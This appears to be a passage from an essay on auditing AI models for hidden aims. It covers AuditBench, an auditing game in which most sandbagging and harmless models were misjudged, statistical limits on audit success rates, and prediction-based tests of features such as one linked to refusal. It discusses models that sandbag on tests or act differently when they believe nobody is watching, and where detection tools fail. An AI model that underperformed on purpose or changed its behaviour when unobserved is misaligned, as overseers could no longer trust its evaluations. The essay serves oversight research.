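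The AuditBench results come from models that may be unusually easy to examine. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant behaviours in these models leaves a small, readable trace, while a harmful tendency that developed over the whole of training might be more diffuse. The investigator was also probably more capable than the models it examined, whereas the concern here is a model more capable than its investigator. And because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, the success rate doesn't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a harmless model.

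*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could distinguish harmless models from models that sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than they could. One team prepared two sandbaggers and three harmless models with odd habits that might look suspicious. Another team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It judged only one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question brought out the sandbaggers' full ability, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team got only two of the five right.

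Deception probes, which read activations, correctly raised suspicion of one sandbagger, but the odd habits set off false alarms. The auditors also struggled to decide how far to trust the probes. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers tried other methods, including sparse autoencoders, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that those methods would have won the game, since it is easier to find a signal when you know where it should be. They also say that ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of auditors are not enough for any statistical guarantee.

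### What would 50 successes out of 50 show?

Suppose a better tool found the planted aim in all 50 test models. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be (1 − m)⁵⁰, which is 5 per cent when m is about 5.8 per cent. The testers could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate was below about 6 per cent. If the tool missed one of the 50, that limit would rise to about 9 per cent. To get the limit below 1 per cent, they would need 299 successes and no misses.

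This calculation treats the 50 cases as independent draws. But AuditBench's 56 models contain only 14 behaviours between them. If a tool's success depended entirely on the behaviour, a perfect score would amount to 14 independent successes, and the limit would be about 19 per cent. All 56 models also come from the same original network, so they count as one case when judging how a tool's results vary between networks.

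The limit also applies only to models drawn in the same way as the test models. Suppose that a fraction q of real models with hidden aims have aims of a kind the testers couldn't plant, and that the tool misses a fraction u of those. The overall miss rate is then (1 − q)m + qu. If the tool misses all such aims, the overall rate could be about 15 per cent when q is 10 per cent, and about 53 per cent when q is 50 per cent, even though m is below 6 per cent. The 50 successes provide no information about q or u, so they put no limit on the overall miss rate.

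Microscopists face a milder form of this problem. A microscope could show every letter on a metal grid but almost nothing in a living cell, because most living material is transparent. Seeing the grid confirms that the lenses work, but not that everything in the specimen is visible. Biologists learned to stain cells with dyes, or to use microscopes that respond to other properties of light. They could tell that something was missing partly because they already knew that cells were there. An examiner who found nothing strange in a more capable mind might have nothing to suggest that they had missed something.

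Testers can extend these checks by planting things they don't fully understand themselves. For example, they could train a model to misbehave only when an odd number of 20 conditions are true, and a computer could calculate exactly when that should happen. Another AI system could invent thousands of more complicated rules. Hewitt and colleagues have already trained Gemma to hit one target that has no simple human description. A tool that could detect such targets would deserve more trust than one that had only detected flattery. But an arbitrary rule may be quite unlike a concept that a capable mind develops because it is useful, so a tool's success rate on planted rules still wouldn't measure how well it detects those concepts.

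### Scoring a reading without understanding it

Researchers can also test a reading by what it predicts. They might predict that the model will refuse a request whenever an unexplained feature, F, is strongly active. They could write the prediction down, run the model on new prompts and count the refusals. Then they could suppress F and see whether the refusals stop. They wouldn't need to know what F stands for, just as Skaer didn't need to know what dense bodies were.

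The random baselines show that such a test also needs comparisons. Suppose F predicts refusals correctly 90 per cent of the time, but a simple program that looks only at the words of the prompt manages 88 per cent. Reading the activations then adds only 2 percentage points. Suppressing F should also have a bigger effect than suppressing a random direction by the same amount. Researchers should choose F before the test instead of trying thousands of features and keeping the one that works.

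If F passed, the researchers would have good evidence that, on prompts like those they tried, F carries information about refusals and the model uses that information. They could then use F to build an alarm or a control without having a word for the concept. That could be very useful with a more capable mind, because it depends much less than translation does on closing the cognitive gap.

They still wouldn't know why the model refused. Predicting refusals correctly doesn't even meet the standard Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model. F might stand for "this request is dangerous" or for "the people watching would want me to refuse". Both could produce the same results in every test, but different results once the model believed nobody was watching. Biologists had the same kind of problem with the dots called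 dense bodies. Hacking says they needed biochemistry, not more microscopy, to find out what the dots were.

Rare behaviour is hard to test by prediction, even when anyone could recognise it. By the same calculation as before, about 3 million independent runs without an incident would put the rate below one in a million. Within that limit, a model used a billion times could still misbehave up to 1,000 times.

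A prediction is also useful as a check only to the extent that researchers can tell whether it came true. Anyone can count refusals, and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. But if researchers predict that suppressing F will make a model's plans safe, they need to be able to recognise a safe plan. With a more capable model, they might have to judge a design for a power grid or a new drug that no human expert could fully understand, and any harm might appear only after people had built the grid or taken the drug.
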